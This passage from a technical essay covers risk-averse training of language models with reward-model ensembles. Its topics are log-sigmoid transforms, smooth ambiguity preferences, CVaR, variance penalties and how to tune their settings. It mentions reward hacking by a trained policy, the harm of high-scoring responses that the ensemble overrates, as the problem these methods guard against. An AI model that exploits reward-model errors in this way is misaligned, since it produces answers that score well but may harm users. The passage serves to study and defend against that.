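| A rare bad response, scored correctly | Makes it matter more relative to small improvements in good responses | No effect if the members agree |
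| An overrated response on which the members disagree | Limits the gain if the score is well above the reference response's | Lowers the score |
| An overrated response on which the members agree | Limits the gain if the score is well above the reference response's | No effect |
| A rare harmful response that all members rate highly | Limits how much more common it becomes, but doesn't make it rarer | No effect |

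Using both gives at least partial protection in the first three rows, but not in the last. If the correct answer is the reference response, training on the log-sigmoid with $\beta = 1$ can at most double the odds of a harmful answer. With $\beta = 0.25$, the odds can rise up to 16-fold, so a harmful answer that the policy used to give once in 10,000 responses could appear 16 times in 10,000. Making the harmful answer rarer requires information from outside the ensemble.

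### One curve for outcomes and one for models

Economists study a similar problem under the name of ambiguity, which means not knowing the right probabilities. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use a separate curve for each kind of caution:

$$V(f) = \int \varphi\Big(\int u(f(s))\, dp(s)\Big)\, d\mu(p)$$

Here $f$ is a choice whose result depends on the state of the world $s$. Each $p$ is a candidate set of probabilities for the states, and $\mu$ gives the credence in each candidate. The inner curve $u$ applies to results and represents caution about chance. The outer curve $\varphi$ applies to the expected utility under each candidate and represents caution about which candidate is right.

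The formula explains a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. A third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are blue or green in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, yet would rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green". No single probability for blue fits both choices, because the first requires it to be below a third and the second above a third.

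A concave $\varphi$ does fit them. Suppose the chance of blue is equally likely to be 0, 1/3 or 2/3, winning has a utility of 1, and $\varphi$ is the square root. The bet on red is then worth 0.58 and the bet on blue 0.46, while "blue or green" is worth 0.82 and "red or green" 0.80.

With $K$ equally credible reward models, the formula becomes

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \varphi\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[u(r_i(x,y))\big]\Big)$$

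If $\varphi$ is linear, this is the outcome-level objective of Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, and if $u$ is linear, it is their model-level objective. As $\varphi$ becomes more and more concave, the objective approaches the expected utility under the worst model. With the log-sigmoid as $u$, policy C ranks first in the earlier three-policy example for any increasing concave $\varphi$.

A straight $\varphi$ doesn't remove caution about the models, because $u$ still penalises their disagreement. In a 2003 working-paper version, Klibanoff and colleagues explain that a concave $\varphi$ means being more cautious about which probabilities are right than about known chances. Exponential curves show this most clearly. Suppose a policy's scores are normally distributed with variance $\sigma_A^2$ under each reward model, and the models' averages are normally distributed around $m$ with variance $\sigma_E^2$.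 The policy is then worth as much as a guaranteed score of

$$m - \frac{a}{2}\,\sigma_A^2 - \frac{b}{2}\,\sigma_E^2$$

where $a$ sets the caution about outputs and $b$ sets the caution about models. When $a = b$, $\varphi$ is a straight line, and it is concave when $b$ is larger.

A drawback of the formula for language models is that it applies $\varphi$ to an average over all prompts, where errors on different prompts largely cancel. Applying $\varphi$ to each response separately merges $\varphi$ and $u$ into a single curve on each score, so there are no longer two settings. To keep both settings and still be pessimistic about individual responses, developers can combine the members' scores for each response into one cautious score, then apply $u$ to it.

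### Objections to a separate curve for ambiguity

Critics have questioned whether $\varphi$ really measures an attitude, and whether the attitude is rational.

In *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, Epstein (2010) imagines a second urn with 90 balls. Thirty are labeled r, and the other sixty are labeled b or g in unknown proportions. One draw from this urn decides whether the remaining balls in the first urn are mixed, all blue or all green. Someone then learns that the second urn has at least 20 b's and 20 g's. A bet on blue should become more attractive, since less is unknown. But by symmetry, the three possible make-ups of the first urn are equally likely both before and after the news, so only a change in $\varphi$ could raise the bet's value. If $\varphi$ changes with the situation, nobody can measure it in one setting and use it in another.

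Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that the candidates should be the possible contents of the second urn, because that is what the news is about. In their version, the second urn has six balls, two of them labelled r, which leaves five possible mixes. Learning that there is at least one b and one g rules out two. With equal credence in each remaining mix and the square root as the curve $\varphi$ throughout, the bet on blue is worth as much as a known 31.2% chance of winning before the news and a 32.7% chance afterwards.

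The reply works for the urns, but it relies on a complete list of candidates, which a reward-model ensemble seldom provides. When members differ only in their random seeds, the spread of their scores doesn't reflect the errors they share. A large penalty that works well with such an ensemble may partly be making up for a spread that is too narrow. The same penalty could then be far too strong for a more varied ensemble, even if the developers' attitude to uncertainty hasn't changed.

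In *The ambiguity aversion literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that Ellsberg's choices lead to behaviour most economists would call irrational, such as paying attention to irrelevant sunk costs or avoiding information. Suppose someone prefers a bet on "blue or green" to one on "red or green", but will learn whether the ball is green before making the final choice. If it is green, both bets win. If it isn't, red has at least a one-in-three chance and blue may have none, so a cautious person picks red. This amounts to betting on "red or green", which they originally considered worse, so they might pay not to be told.

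In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that such behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The problem matters less for training on a fixed set of reward models, because no new information arrives between the choice of objective and the result. It could matter when developers decide whether to collect more comparisons, and they shouldn't base that decision on a pessimistic objective.

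Another objection, a technical one, is that Klibanoff and colleagues identify $\varphi$ and $\mu$ partly from bets on which probabilities are right. Epstein notes that people rarely make such bets outside a laboratory. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, instead derive the formula from preferences over ordinary choices. They pay particular attention to the case where the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. For reward models, such data would have to include comparisons involving the unusual responses a policy may learn to produce.

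### One risk measure for both

A simpler approach pools all the uncertainty and applies a single risk measure. In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter and colleagues do this with 1R2R, a method that learns to control simulated systems from a fixed set of past data. It trains seven models of the environment and keeps the best five. At each simulated step, it draws ten possible next states from the five models together and uses CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, to make the bad ones more likely.

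The variances from chance and from disagreement between models add up in the pool, but the penalties don't. For normal distributions, CVaR subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ the penalty is 1.755 times the standard deviation. A standard deviation of 4 from the models alone gives a penalty of 7.0 points, and a standard deviation of 3 from chance alone gives 5.3, but together they give only 8.8. If the models already disagree a lot, a policy can therefore become much more variable with little extra penalty.

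Rigter and colleagues tested 1R2R on exchanging currency before a deadline and choosing drug doses for simulated HIV patients. CODAC, an older method, handles chance and unfamiliar actions with separate techniques. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert that wasn't trained to avoid bad outcomes.

| Method | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, average |
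|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| Without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| With one model instead of five | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |

In the currency task, risk aversion doubled the score on the worst runs but lowered the average score by about 21 points. Replacing the ensemble with a single model, which leaves only caution about chance, made little difference there. The replacement seemed to matter more in the HIV task, but the single-model result for the worst 10% varied widely between seeds (standard deviation 12.4).

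Caution about the models mattered more in robot simulations with no randomness. On one dataset for a hopping robot, 1R2R scored 92.9, compared with 55.3 without risk aversion. Training without risk aversion became unstable on several of the twelve datasets.

The method also failed in some tests. With strong random forces and a mix of expert and mediocre data, its worst 10% of runs on a walking robot averaged 10.8, compared with 60.2 for a method with no risk aversion. Enlarging the ensemble from five models to fifteen gave similar or worse results on most of the walking-robot datasets. Rigter and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the length of the simulated runs by testing policies in the real environment, which people who have only past data can't do.

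Applying CVaR at every step can produce much more caution than you would expect from the value of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the adversary can raise the probability of any next state by at most 11% at each step. Over 100 steps, these increases compound and can make a bad sequence about 38,000 times more likely. A method that applied CVaR to each token of a long response would have the same problem.

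Rigter and colleagues suggest, as future work, separate settings for the two kinds of risk aversion, using the composite risk measures of Eriksson and colleagues. They think this could matter if the estimates of either uncertainty are poorly calibrated. That concern applies to language models, because developers can sample a policy's outputs as often as they like, but a reward-model ensemble may miss much of the error in its scores. Separate settings would let developers correct for that missed error without changing how cautious the policy is about output variability.

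### Language-model work is scarce

Few papers describe training a language model with both kinds of risk aversion. Liu and colleagues and Chittepu and colleagues protect against very low-scoring outputs but take the learned scores as given. Banerjee and colleagues penalise uncertain scores but are risk-neutral about output variability. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) does the same. It predicts a reward distribution for each response, estimates uncertainty by comparing that distribution with those of recent responses, and lowers the reward accordingly.

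Two papers from 2026 come close to combining the two approaches. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* combines ensemble disagreement with variability among human annotators, rather than variability in the policy's outputs. It reports almost no safety violations with 10% to 30% noise in the annotations. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* places both kinds of uncertainty under one heading and recommends CVaR training, along with abstaining or asking for clarification when the model is unsure, but it doesn't test an objective that contains both.

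*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is mathematically closer to using both, since it optimises concave utilities under uncertainty. Its language-model experiment trains Pythia-70M to be helpful within a limit on harm, but shows only that the algorithm converges. The experiment's objective is linear in how often the policy gives each response, so it has no aversion to output variability.

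The missing experiment would compare four policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model: one trained with neither kind of caution, two with one kind each, and one with both. People would rate the responses, and the test prompts would include some that provoke rare failures. Without such results, the case for combining the methods rests on their separate results and on the arithmetic.

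### Subtract first, then transform

Wang and colleagues say that averaging reward models complements the log-sigmoid and that developers could use the two together. The result depends on the order of the steps.

Suppose one reward model scores a response 2 points above the reference response and another scores it 8 points above. The scores differ by 6, but after the log-sigmoid they are −0.127 and −0.0003, a difference of only 0.13. The table compares this disputed response with one that both models score 2.5 points above the reference. The variance penalty uses $\lambda = 1/3$.

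| Procedure | Disputed response | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores, then transform | −0.007 | −0.079 |
| Transform each score, then average | −0.064 | −0.079 |
| Transform each score, average, then subtract the variance penalty | −0.065 | −0.079 |
| Average the scores, subtract the variance penalty, then transform | −0.127 | −0.079 |
| Take the minimum before or after transforming | −0.127 | −0.079 |

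A variance penalty applied after the transform has almost no effect, because the transformed scores have a variance of 0.004. The disputed response still ranks first. Before the transform, the variance is 9, so the penalty lowers the disputed response's average from 5 to 2 and puts the agreed response ahead.

A larger $\lambda$ doesn't fix the wrong order. Lowering the disputed response's score to −0.127 after the transform would require a $\lambda$ of about 16. If two models scored another response −8 and −2, that $\lambda$ would subtract about 138 points from its score. The penalty would be weakest on high-scoring responses, where reward hacking is most likely, and very large on responses that already score badly.

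Taking the minimum gives the same result in either order because an increasing curve keeps the lowest score lowest. The same is true of the median and of the second-lowest score in a larger ensemble.

Transforming each score and then averaging is already somewhat pessimistic, by Jensen's inequality. It gives the disputed response, whose average score is 5, the same value as a response that every model scores 2.7. This is close to the pessimistic formula of Hahami and colleagues with $\beta = 1$, because $\log\sigma(z)$ is almost equal to $-e^{-z}$ when $z$ is large. The protection is weaker when only one member of a larger ensemble dissents. If four models score a response 8 and one scores it 2, it gets the same value as a response that all five score about 3.7. Averaging adds almost no pessimism far below the reference, where the curve is nearly straight.

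A sensible order is therefore to measure each member's score relative to its own score for the reference response, combine those leads cautiously, and transform the result:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\bar d(x,y) - \lambda\, s^2(x,y)\big)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\bar d$ is the members' average lead over the reference response and $s^2$ is the variance of those leads. Subtracting each member's own reference score removes the arbitrary constants that would otherwise inflate $s^2$. In best-of-N, only the penalty can then change which response wins.

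### Counting the same doubt twice

Combining methods can penalise the same disagreement twice. Suppose developers subtract a penalty of 3 from both scores of the disputed response, then put the results, −1 and 5, into a pooled CVaR. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the response gets −1, although the lower of the two reward models' original scores was 2. The pooled CVaR already accounted for the disagreement, so the developers should have left out the penalty.

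CVaR can also magnify a penalty that isn't redundant. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a three-point penalty on a response in the worst fifth counts as 15 points. An unusual but good answer can then score like a catastrophic one only because its estimated reward is uncertain.

The log-sigmoid also magnifies the effect of an excessive penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the disputed response's score falls nine points, from 5 to −4. This loss is three times the gain from improving another response from 2 to 5 on raw scores, and about 33 times that gain after the log-sigmoid. If the doubt was unfounded, training strongly steers the model away from a good response.

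The KL penalty also links the two kinds of risk aversion if developers follow Hahami and colleagues' rule, $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$, because they usually need a smaller $\beta$ with the log-sigmoid. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25 would raise $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2 and reduce the disputed response's score before the transform from 0.5 to −13. Setting $\lambda$ separately is safer with a concave transform.

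The right amount of caution depends partly on who bears the risk. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, warns that preparing for the worst model can reduce performance in most cases to improve it in a very unlikely one. Rigter also notes that being neutral about chance makes sense when a policy runs many times and good and bad results average out. Results may average out for a company that answers a million questions, but that doesn't help the person who receives the dangerous painkiller dose.

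A stronger risk-aversion setting does not always make a policy more cautious. In an option-pricing test by Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, the weakest of three risk-averse settings produced overly cautious behaviour, while the two stronger ones produced behaviour much like that from ordinary training. This is the reverse of what the formula predicts, so the difference probably came from the training process. Developers therefore need to check how a trained policy behaves rather than infer it from the setting.

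### Choosing the settings

Held-out data can help most with choosing $\lambda$. *RewardUQ* treats calibration against true preference probabilities as a goal for uncertainty-aware reward models, and developers can apply the same idea to lower bounds. Suppose a group of responses scores one point above the reference after the penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people should prefer them to the reference at least 73% of the time. If people do so only 60% of the time in 200 new comparisons, the gap is about four standard errors, so either $\lambda$ is too small or the members share an error that no reasonable $\lambda$ would remove.

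The responses in this test should come from policies trained with several values of $\beta$, because ensemble disagreement on ordinary text is weak evidence about the responses that a heavily trained policy gives. The comparisons should come from people, or at least from a judge not trained on the ensemble's data.

Choosing $\alpha$ is mainly a judgement about how much average quality to give up for better worst cases. Data can show how much each option lowers average quality. The amount of data also limits how small $\alpha$ can usefully be, since a test with 1,000 rated responses has only ten in its worst 1%. The log-sigmoid instead requires choosing a reference response, which marks the quality above which further improvement matters little.

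It makes sense to choose $\beta$ last, by training with several values and stopping before human ratings start to fall. Comparing the log-sigmoid with raw scores at one shared $\beta$ would not separate the effect of the curve from the effect of staying closer to the starting model.

Testing every combination of five values for each setting would take 125 training runs, compared with at most 15 if developers choose the settings one at a time. The larger search also makes the policy with the best test result look better than it is. If all 125 policies were equally good and the errors in their test results were independent and normal, the best result would be too high by about 2.6 standard errors on average. Developers can correct for this by retesting the chosen policy on data not used in the search.

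A final test could also include a formal limit on average harm, like the one in the HC-RLHF method (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, 2025). That limit applies to harm as the learned cost model measures it, so people would still need to rate some of the responses that the cost model scores as safe.
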